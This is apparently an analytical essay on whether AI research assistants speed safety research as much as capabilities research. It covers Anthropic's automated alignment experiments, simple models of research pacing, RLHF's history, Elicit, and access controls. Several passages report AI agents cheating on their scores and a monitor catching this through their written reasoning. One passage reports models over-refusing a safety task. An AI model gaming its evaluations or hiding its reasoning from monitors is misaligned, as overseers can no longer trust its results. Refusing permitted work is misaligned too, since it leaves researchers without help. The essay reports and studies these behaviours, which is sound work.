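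Two months later he cut the estimate for the same project to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, where each run took more than three hours instead of less than one and the measurements were harder to interpret. His coding speed had not changed, but more of the job was now waiting for runs and thinking carefully about which variation made sense. One commenter thought that even for the tedious parts, better software for running experiments would help more than agents.

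METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that seven METR employees had done with Claude Code. Such estimates are likely to overstate the total time saved, because the transcripts leave out work done without AI. People also tend to do tasks they specialise in, so they would have been quicker without AI than the typical engineer assumed in the estimates.

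### Automated alignment research in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment went beyond assistance. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that helps the stronger model do better than its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

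Two human researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000. Both models in the experiment were small open-weight models from Alibaba, so the work also relied on a free model hub.

The agents' best method transferred unevenly to new tasks. It scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, though the coding score was still twice the human result. Their second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only that method. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong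 model choose it, ignoring the teacher.

Anthropic chose a problem with a single clear score, and it acknowledges that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research does. Wehner makes the same point with the feedback factor. But an assistant that handles the well-defined problems could still help with the vague ones by freeing researchers' time. In the technical report on the experiment, Anthropic argues that time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from riskier ideas that need human judgement.

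By August 2026, Anthropic had extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Existing tests measured each one. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and repeated the process. It closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score without harming the abilities that Anthropic measured. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones used in its experiments.

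Anthropic compared Claude with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the methods of six experienced researchers. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their methods, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

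The agents mostly refined published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one known technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. This kind of work could still be useful to a commercial model's alignment team. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and over 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method used about 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic estimates is roughly 15,000 times fewer than its normal procedure uses.

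An automated monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent records, or 2.4%. It found them largely because the model tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not. The tests are also proxies for real misbehaviour, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them, and an agent that works by raising a score can't work on them until someone builds a benchmark.

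## If everyone works faster, does safety research lose ground?

A tool that speeds up AI research leaves safety researchers less time before dangerous AI arrives, but it also lets them get more done in that time. If it speeds up safety research and other AI research equally, safety researchers finish exactly as much work before dangerous AI arrives as they would have without the tool. That result depends on some strong assumptions, the least plausible of which is that extra research labor can always make up for lost time.

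### The simplest case

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once capabilities researchers have done K units of work. They do C units a year, so this takes K/C years. Safety researchers do S units a year, so by then they have done:

safety work done in time = S × K/C

A tool then multiplies the capabilities rate by m_c and the safety rate by m_s:

safety work done in time = (m_s × S) × K/(m_c × C) = (m_s/m_c) × (S × K/C)

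The tool multiplies the amount of safety work by the ratio of the two speed-ups, so the amount stays the same if they are equal. The table uses S = 1, C = 10 and K = 100.

| Effect of the tool | Years until AI is dangerous | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 10 |
| Doubles both | 5 | 10 |
| Safety × 1.5, capabilities × 2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Safety × 2, capabilities × 1.5 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
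| Capabilities × 10, safety unchanged | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the tool adds ten units a year to capabilities research and only one to safety research, yet safety research loses no ground. More capabilities researchers make the starting position worse, because a larger C leaves less time, but they don't affect whether the tool improves that position.

The critic of OpenAI's plan who argued that a dangerous system is easier to build than a safe one could accept all of this. If a safe system takes 20 units of safety work, researchers fall 10 units short whether or not they have a tool that speeds up both fields equally. The tool brings the failure forward by five years, which is a loss to anyone alive then, but it does not cause the failure.

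The share of each field that adopts a tool matters. If a tool doubles its users' output, and 80% of capabilities researchers but only 40% of safety researchers adopt it, average output grows to 1.8 times its previous level in capabilities and 1.4 times in safety. Relative to capabilities work, safety work then falls from 10 units to 7.8.

Safety research can also lose ground if its speed-up comes later. Suppose capabilities research speeds up fivefold at once, and safety research does the same only after half the capabilities work is finished. If each half takes a year, safety researchers do one unit of work in the first year and five in the second. They end with six units instead of the ten they would have done with an immediate speed-up. This matters because Wehner expects most capabilities areas to reach a tenfold speed-up first.

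The last row of the table resembles the scenario that most worries Joe Carlsmith. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he describes AI labour massively speeding up capabilities while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans. He concludes that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, even though it could fail in many ways.

### Work that has to happen in order

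Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on alignment theory, criticized this kind of reasoning in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He occasionally heard researchers defend work that advanced capabilities by saying it advanced alignment more, which in the terms used here means a ratio above 1. Soares thought most such work did more harm than good.

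His example is a safe system that takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If human-level AI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

A smaller version fits the running example. A six-year chain of safety research, in which each step needs the result of the one before, fits into ten years but not into five. A tool that doubles safety output by letting people run twice as many projects at once does nothing for the chain. A tool that halves the time each step takes cuts the chain to three years, so it still fits. If the chain takes L years, the tool makes its steps m_q times as fast, and T is the number of years available without the tool,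 the chain fits when:

L/m_q ≤ T/m_c

If L = 6, T = 10 and capabilities research goes twice as fast, the steps must go at least 1.2 times as fast to finish in time. If the chain took nine years instead of six, they would have to go at least 1.8 times as fast.

Soares expects the sequential work to be mostly theoretical, because it depends on somebody finding the right concepts. He thinks technical fields often develop around subtly wrong ideas, which a new generation has to master before it can replace them. Observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people. Assistants probably help least with the theoretical work. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, written by an interpretability researcher, concludes that the gain depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical a project is.

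Some readers of Soares' note doubted that the chain is so long. One pointed out that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as they did in wartime. Another replied that engineers can do this only after somebody has worked out what to build, which nobody has yet done for alignment. A third proposed "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers use today's aligned models to help align slightly stronger ones before anyone builds them, and never need a complete theory. This would replace one long chain with many short ones, but it works only if alignment stays ahead at every step.

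Another reader asked whether building advanced AI also requires work that must be done in sequence. If it does, and safety-minded researchers contribute only to the work that people can do in parallel, they would hardly make advanced AI arrive sooner. The reader guessed that Soares would see little sequential work left in building it. Anyone who thinks developers can get there by scaling up current methods would agree with Soares.

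AI assistants might speed up the chain itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers at Anthropic now work about ten times as fast. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, rather than gaining nine colleagues, who would get in one another's way. If theoretical safety work sped up as much, a 25-year chain would take two and a half years. But she inferred her figure from the company's overall progress, which consists largely of capabilities research on problems with clear answers.

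### Laws and regulators

Some protection against dangerous AI comes from outside research, and a faster research tool may do nothing to speed it up. If a government needs seven years to draft a law, pass it, hire inspectors and begin enforcing it, and dangerous AI is ten years away, the regulator has three years of practice before it arrives. If a tool doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, dangerous AI arrives in five years, two years before enforcement begins, even though safety researchers have done as much work as they would have without the tool. Assistants can help officials draft rules, but they do little to hurry an election or a negotiation between parties.

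The seven years are invented, but the process is still at an early stage. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was proposing principles for AI legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Slowing capabilities research leaves more time for both laws and sequential work. Halving C in the running example gives everyone 20 years and doubles the safety work to 20 units. Amodei made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

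OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a way to tie capabilities research to safety research. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would limit how capable its models may become, and would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Suppose the milestone takes 10 units of safety work, and without a new tool both the milestone and the limit would be reached in 10 years. If the tool makes safety research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research twice as fast, capabilities researchers reach the limit after 5 years, when only 7.5 units of safety work are done. They then wait another 1.7 years for the rest. The company still crosses the limit sooner, after 6.7 years instead of 10, but with all 10 units of safety work done.

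This works only if every company that could reach the limit agrees to wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even after accounting for companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement.

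### Computing power

A shortage of GPUs could favour safety research. Suppose capabilities researchers spend 60% of each project waiting for experiments to run, safety researchers spend 30%, and an assistant makes everything else ten times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, and safety research by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in 10 years, it now arrives in 6.4, but by then safety researchers have done as much work as they would have done in 17.3 years at the old pace.

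The percentages are made up for illustration, but there is good evidence that limited computing power offsets much of what capabilities researchers gain from working faster. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on a small team's 11-week review of the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

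Cotra gets from that doubling to her tenfold figure in three steps. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Researchers speed up only the algorithms, so those must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about ten times.

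So roughly ten times the labour produced twice the progress. Safety research that runs on a single GPU might lose much less of the gain. If the same assistants made it five times as productive while capabilities research doubled its pace, safety researchers would have half the time, but the work they finished in time would still rise from 10 units to 25. Nobody has measured the productivity gain for safety research, and Anthropic's staff have internal models that most outside safety researchers lack.

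A company can also respond to a shortage of computing power by buying more. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the formula Kwa used, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power for experiments. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers speed up therefore has a strong reason to give them more GPUs. After allowing for the added GPUs, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, because Tadepalli is writing about the GPUs that run experiments.

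The GPU shortage therefore protects safety research only until developers can get more GPUs. The largest developers can do that over several years, but university groups usually can't.

People also disagree about how far better software can replace hardware in the long run. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, which makes progress look fairly independent of hardware. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats better algorithms as partly a product of spending on compute, so in its model a slowdown in compute also slows growth in the length of task that AI can complete. If this is right, a limit on GPUs would hold back capabilities research even when assistants supply nearly unlimited labour.

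### Can researchers do safety work ahead of time?

The simple case treats a unit of safety work as equally useful in the first year and the last. Suppose instead that only work on nearly dangerous models counts, and such models exist only during the last 20 units of capabilities work. At the original speed, that stretch lasts two years and safety researchers do two useful units. If both fields speed up equally, safety researchers still do two. But assistants are likely to be strongest at the end, and if they make both fields ten times as fast, the whole stretch lasts about ten weeks. A six-month experiment would not finish in that time, and neither would an outside review.

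Soares imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who welcomes the final stretch because there would then be a real misaligned system to study. Many more talented people and much more money would also go toward the problem, so a few calendar years could contain a great many researcher-years. Soares answered that the extra people would mostly speed up work that was not holding back progress.

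One reader of the note suggested that the key period begins when people roughly understand how to build human-level AI and ends when some system becomes far more intelligent than humans. On this view, keeping actual systems close to the limit of what is possible could lengthen that period, presumably because it leaves less room for a sudden jump. Another reader could not see why capabilities work would lengthen the period instead of making it start and end earlier. Depending on who is right, a tool that speeds up ordinary capabilities research could give safety researchers more or less time with relevant systems.

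### Does safety research need frontier models?

The value of early work depends largely on whether safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones at the time. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic gave the need to study such models as a major reason for its existence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same year that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If they are right, capabilities research partly makes up for the time it takes away from safety work by giving researchers models worth studying. Their critics hold that theory and weaker models are enough for most safety work, and that faster capabilities research mainly leaves less time for it.

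A 2026 analysis tested both views on 477 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model to judge how much each work's central result depended on frontier models.

| Group | Weaker models, or none, were enough | Stronger models helped | A frontier model was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 works | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most-cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Works with authors at frontier companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

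The need for frontier models varied by subject. None of the 43 theoretical works needed or benefited from one, and weaker models were enough for 86.5% of interpretability works. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest share of works that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%, probably because researchers can't test a safeguard against sabotage on a model too weak to attempt sabotage.

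The first two columns are hard to tell apart. The analyst labelled ten works by hand and agreed with the language model on only five, though the other five differed by one level and no disagreement involved the last column. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where reliance on frontier models is probably highest. Outsiders without access to a frontier model would tend to choose projects that didn't need one, so finished papers understate how much they would have used one.

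The trend over time helps reconcile the two sides. Before 2023, 88% of works needed only weaker models or none. That share fell to 61% in 2023, after capable chatbots arrived, then barely changed while the best models improved greatly. Safety researchers did gain from earlier capabilities progress, since a 2025 paper on deceptive chatbots would have been hard to write with the models of 2019. But the previous generation has remained useful for research each time a new one arrived. This suggests that there is a backlog of safety work people could do now, and that a tool that makes the next generation arrive sooner adds little to it.

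Weaker models also remain useful after stronger ones appear. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* gives as one minor reason that researchers can learn from how a behaviour changes as models become more capable, which requires comparing models at several capability levels.

A safety researcher can study a frontier model or use it as an assistant while studying something else, and the debate often conflates the two. *Model access for third parties* treats access for the two purposes as about equally important. Theorists may have no reason to study a frontier model and still fall behind if capabilities researchers have a much better assistant.

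Outsiders whose work does involve studying such models often don't have enough access to them. In interviews reported in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, researchers said this frequently limited their work, though what they needed varied greatly by subject. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) want AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their large private models for outsiders to examine. This would allow more safety work to be done early, provided that results on the small version hold for the large one.

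### What matters besides the number of users

A tool's user count is a poor guide to whether safety research loses ground. For example, two hypothetical tools might each have a million users. Tool A speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1.5, doubles safety output, and makes each step of a sequential project 10% faster. Tool B speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1.1, raises safety output by 5%, and doesn't speed up sequential work.

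| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AI is dangerous | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Safety work done by then | 13.3 units | 9.5 units |
| Six-year chain of research | Finishes after 5.5 years | Finishes after 6 years |
| Seven-year path to a working regulator | Four months too late | Two years early |

Tool A favours safety research and is clearly the better of the two by the simple ratio. If a safe system takes 12 units of safety work, only Tool A gets researchers to that total. But if researchers already know enough to build a safe system, and the main danger is a company that ignores what they know, Tool A does harm because it brings the danger forward to before a regulator could have stopped that company. In that case Tool B does almost no harm, even though it slightly favours capabilities research.

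Judging a real tool therefore requires knowing what safety research lacks, as well as how much the tool speeds up each field. More agents can help with a backlog of experiments, but theoretical work in which each step depends on the last needs each step to take less time. The tool's effect on capabilities depends on how long GPUs remain scarce and whether developers have agreed to stop at a limit until safety work catches up.

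The number of users matters for AI assistants in one way that it did not for a free framework. Paying customers, including safety researchers, bring in revenue that the supplier can spend on capabilities research.

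## Can shared tools be directed towards safety researchers?

People have tried two ways to give safety researchers a larger share of a tool's benefits. Some built tools for safety work, but most of the users soon came from outside safety research. Others restricted who could use a tool or what they could use it for, which worked better when the supplier ran the tool on its own computers than when it handed over a copy.

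### How a safety technique became a product feature

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as alignment research. A pre-trained model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From thousands of such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict what people prefer:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

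If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a model might behave well until it can do serious damage. He was more interested in possible fixes, such as having AI assistants help people evaluate harder work. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they ignored its deeper flaws. He hoped a working version would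 change their minds.

A 2017 prototype of RLHF on language models was too weak to be worth scaling up, and a larger team finished its first language project in 2019. In a follow-up paper, the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members began using it in them. OpenAI published its methods and some of its code, and after ChatGPT's success, free libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL let anyone who could fine-tune a model use RLHF too. The student who wants her chatbot to stand by its correct answers could use one of these libraries. Reserving RLHF for safety would have been hard because it makes models do what people want, which customers pay for.

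Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile. He argues that researchers learn more from building a basic method and watching it fail than from predicting its failures, and that more ambitious proposals use the same parts. He also thinks it did little to speed up AI, because other people would have developed RLHF eventually and, in early 2023, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Avoiding RLHF might have slowed progress for a while, but he expected a faster and more abrupt catch-up later. He compares avoiding it for that reason to opposing a better tax code so that people will resent taxes more.

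In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader he calls Oliver objected that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Oliver thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They came closer to agreeing after Oliver explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%.

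| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Oliver | ChatGPT's release | 8 to 16 weeks |

Oliver's estimate is higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment does. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

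These are guesses, but if powerful AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, its arriving 16 weeks sooner would leave safety researchers with about 3% less time. RLHF would make up for that if it made the rest of their work about 3% more productive, which is a small gain to expect from a method that so much alignment research now builds on. Oliver's other worry is harder to offset. He thought that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, and that both were much less careful than the leading AI laboratories of the time.

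Weeks after the post, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its hostile replies. Oliver cited another reader's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could decide whether a chatbot was fit to sell. This is weak evidence because Sydney also ran on a newer model and could search the web. Christiano conceded that he had expected the follow-up methods to start working on fairly small models, when in fact they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

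### What happened to Elicit

Ought, a non-profit research group, built the research assistant Elicit with safety in mind. In *Elicit*, a 2022 progress report and plan, Ought wrote that it wanted AI to help more with forecasting, planning and qualitative research than with persuasion or military robotics. It also wanted to test a safer way of building AI. It divided literature review into about ten smaller tasks, such as finding papers, summarising them and extracting details of the people studied, so that humans could check each step, rather than training a model on whether its final answer is good, as developers often do.

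About 1,500 people used Elicit each month at that time. At least 8% of them, or about 120, had ties to the rationality or effective altruism communities, which have long worried about AI risk. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that works on AI policy, cited Elicit in three publications.

In September 2023 Ought made Elicit a separate public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, so that it could raise money and grow (Ought 2023). Christiano was one of the three directors who approved the sale. At the time Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users, some of them at OpenAI and at the drug companies Genentech and Novartis. By February 2025 it reported more than 400,000. If all of the roughly 1,100 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had used Elicit every month, they would have made up about 0.3%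 of its users.

Safety researchers could each have benefited a lot from the tool despite being a small share of its users, but it suited other fields better. In 2022 it worked best on questions about the effect of one thing on another, which are common in medicine and social science. It probably saved a medical reviewer far more time than it saved an interpretability researcher, who spends more of the day on experiments.

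Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update, reports agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies. Their staff use Elicit for health economics, which estimates whether a treatment is worth its cost. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D* mentions more than 500 conversations with drug companies and outside advisers. Elicit needed revenue to grow, and drug companies could pay for its product. The company admits that health economics isn't the field most central to managing the arrival of advanced AI. It chose the field because the work is important, hard to check and profitable, and it plans to expand into policy and government later.

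It is harder to judge whether Elicit has changed how others build AI. In 2023 it expected customers who saw its checkable steps to demand the same of other products, and model developers to respond. Elicit reported in 2026 that AI was still progressing fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. It was still trying to break harder tasks into steps that people or models could verify.

### An assistant trained by safety researchers

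Abram Demski, who worked on alignment theory, proposed a more targeted tool in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). He had found Anthropic's Claude useful for programming but nearly useless for his own work in mathematics and philosophy, although both kinds of work involve turning informal ideas into precise formal ones. Claude mostly agreed with him and repeated his points back. Demski ran no systematic test, and the models he used are long out of date.

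One proposal was to pair safety researchers with engineers. A researcher would use the model for real work and highlight the passages it got wrong. The software would offer corrections and draft a rule to prevent similar mistakes, then show how the model would answer other questions under that rule. The researcher could revise the rule until the side effects looked acceptable. Over time the model would collect the field's corrections, somewhat like a wiki.

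Demski wanted these researchers to have their own approach to alignment, separate from building AI assistants. Otherwise the plan would be circular, with researchers using AI to speed up alignment research that consisted of using AI to speed up alignment research.

He suspected that models could become much better at safety research without improving much elsewhere. This is more plausible for specialised knowledge, such as which alignment proposals have already failed and why, than for habits of reasoning. A model that learns to criticise a vague argument instead of praising it would be just as useful to someone designing a larger training run. Any company could also copy the feedback software.

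Specialised knowledge may not require retraining. One commenter described an existing chatbot that looks up passages in a database of alignment articles before it answers. Another pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary programming and mathematics, where general assistants already help. Theorists would therefore gain the most from Demski's tool, but they are few and can't pay much. According to Demski, small groups could afford to fine-tune models with about 8 billion weights in 2024, but the flexible learning he wanted appeared only above about 40 billion. Without a subsidy, the tool might follow the same path as Elicit.

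### Terms of use, licences and gated downloads

Google runs Colab on its own machines, so it can stop a running program. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab prohibits cracking passwords, attacking websites and sharing files through torrents, among other uses. Free users also may not train chess programs or run some kinds of distributed computing, but paying users can. Google says it limits free use to keep machines available for students and poorly funded groups.

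In 2022 Google added deepfakes to its list of prohibited uses of Colab. Deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos, usually of real people. eMarketer's *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI bans training models in lab* reports that people who tried to run the program DeepFaceLab got a warning that they might lose access to Colab, but a similar program, FaceSwap, still ran normally. In The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in its own cloud service Colab*, FaceSwap's co-developer Matt Tora says he assumed that Google wanted to save computing power for researchers and had no ethical motive. At first it was unclear whether the ban covered paying users. A later version of the list prohibits deepfakes on every machine Google manages for Colab.

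The ban made free deepfakes harder to produce, but in the same list Google tells people who want fewer restrictions to use their own computers or rent a dedicated machine. Google also won't explain how it detects abuse, so outsiders can't check how well the ban works. A similar rule about research topics would be much harder to enforce, because Google can recognise a well-known deepfake program by its code, but a safety experiment and a capabilities experiment may both be a few hundred lines of PyTorch.

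Meta tried to restrict LLaMA with a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. The weights leaked through a link that somebody posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded.

The licence still affected people who respected it. Companies couldn't legally build products on LLaMA, so other groups spent time and computing power on substitutes that anyone could use commercially, such as OpenLLaMA, while people who ignored the licence got the original at once. A restriction that depends on good faith therefore disadvantages the more cautious part of the field, even when it is meant to favour them. In July 2023 Meta allowed all but the largest technology companies to use the next version, Llama 2, commercially.

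Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, so that users must log in, share contact details and accept the terms before they can download it. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta gated Llama 2, but other users soon uploaded ungated copies to the same site, so Meta's list of people who requested access doesn't include everyone who downloaded the model. The site also hosts thousands of models without safeguards.

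### Compute grants and special access

Computing power is easier to direct towards safety researchers than model weights are, because nobody can copy a GPU-hour and pass it on. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, set up a free cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for safety researchers, enough for 64 projects at a time with four GPUs each. The cluster is equivalent to about 114 H100s (at 2.25 A100s per H100), which would cost about $2.7 million a year to rent at $2.74 an hour each. The UK's AI Security Institute began offering grants and Amazon cloud credits for alignment research in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside safety researchers free credits to use their models. NAIRR, by contrast, supports research in any field.

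Grant reviewers can judge a project's purpose before it starts, which software can't do well. But funders can't control what happens to the results, and a grant for RLHF in 2018 would have looked like an excellent safety grant. Grants are also small. The Center for AI Safety's cluster has about 1% as many GPUs as the 24,000-GPU clusters that large AI developers rent.

Companies can also give chosen researchers early access to a model. In December 2024 OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply to test its unreleased models o3 and o3-mini. In *Early access for safety testing*, it asked for experiments that existing models couldn't support, such as comparing AI agents with human experts at AI research or testing whether a model schemes. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini three weeks later and o3 in April, so successful applicants had early access for weeks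 or a few months at most. The programme was for studying the models and didn't set out to provide an assistant for the researchers' other work.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos in spring 2026. As Elicit notes, the company kept the model from the public because people could use it to find software flaws and break into networks. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix such flaws first. This is the clearest form of differential access, but it favoured cybersecurity over AI safety research. It also favoured Anthropic, whose research staff were already using the model and reporting that it made them several times as productive. Most outside safety researchers had only weaker models.

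A supplier can also exclude a particular customer. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025 because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Excluding capabilities researchers in general would be much harder, since many share an employer with safety researchers.

Upadhyay and colleagues want companies to release small "analog" models, which outsiders could study without being vetted for access to the large ones. But they expect the models to support fundamental AI research more broadly, so releasing them would widen access for everyone and wouldn't specifically favour safety research.

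### When mentioning safety leads to a refusal

General safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to help. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an attempt to produce harmless examples to set beside dangerous ones in a test set. The task was to rewrite a harmful request and its background text as a safe passage of similar length and technical level. Four models each attempted the same 100 items three times, with and without the phrase "for AI safety research" in the instructions.

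The phrase led Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but it produced poor or incomplete answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its slower reasoning mode, completed the task.

This small experiment tested one phrase on one task, with models that companies have since replaced. Some caution was reasonable because the models had to read harmful material, even though the output was harmless. People who want dangerous information also claim to be researchers, and a model can't check the claim. The result still shows that an honest explanation can make a tool less useful to a safety researcher. The researcher suspects that staff at AI companies have less restricted versions. If so, safeguards on public models widen the gap between safety researchers inside and outside those companies, and access for verified researchers would narrow it.

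### Should each new model work on safety first?

A more ambitious proposal is for companies to use each new model only for safety research during its first month. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and each one makes its researchers 1.5 times as productive as the one before. In those three months, both safety and capabilities researchers would normally do work that would have taken 4.5 months with the old model. If capabilities researchers had to keep using the old model for the first month, they would do only 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 months of such work, while safety researchers would still do 4.5.

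By the simple ratio, the amount of safety work finished before AI becomes dangerous would rise by 12.5%. All of that gain comes from slowing capabilities research, because the company's safety researchers would have had the new model from the first day anyway. They would gain more if the company also gave them the computing power their colleagues weren't using that month. Safety researchers elsewhere would gain nothing from early use unless the company gave them access too.

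The company would also have to delay the public release. Otherwise, capabilities researchers at rival companies could buy access to the model while the company's own capabilities researchers were still waiting. Delay costs revenue, and *Proposal*, a post about who should oversee access to dangerous models, notes that AI companies profit directly from releasing them. But companies sometimes wait longer than a month for other reasons, as OpenAI did between announcing o3 and releasing it. For such a model, the main drawback would be slower internal research. This drawback would be greater for models that speed up research more, so companies would be most tempted to break the rule for the models where it matters most.

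Outside auditors are the most obvious people to check compliance. *What AI companies should do* recommends that, by the time AI can triple the pace of research, companies show auditors their risk assessments and release plans and provide more information on request. Auditors could also examine records of who used a new model, which would make it easy to see whether the pre-training team had logged in during the first month. They would need training records too, because a company could use a nearly finished version and declare the model complete later.

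Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder. RLHF would have qualified, and so would the method that Claude Sonnet 5 found for aligning a stronger Claude model, though that method could also make a commercial product cheaper to train. A company under pressure could truthfully describe a lot of its product work as safety research.

Competitors might be better at spotting violations. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that a company that starts using a model internally must also offer it to researchers at other AI companies. Rivals would then know that the model existed and have a reason to complain if their access was late or incomplete. But the rule would also give the model to rivals' capabilities researchers unless it was limited to safety teams, and then someone would have to decide who belonged to a safety team.

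Even with perfect enforcement, some of the benefit would go to people outside safety research. Safety researchers would spend the month learning how to get good work out of the model and writing software to manage groups of agents. Their colleagues could use both as soon as the month ended. Publishing the results would help outside safety researchers, but it would also give competitors anything useful for capabilities.

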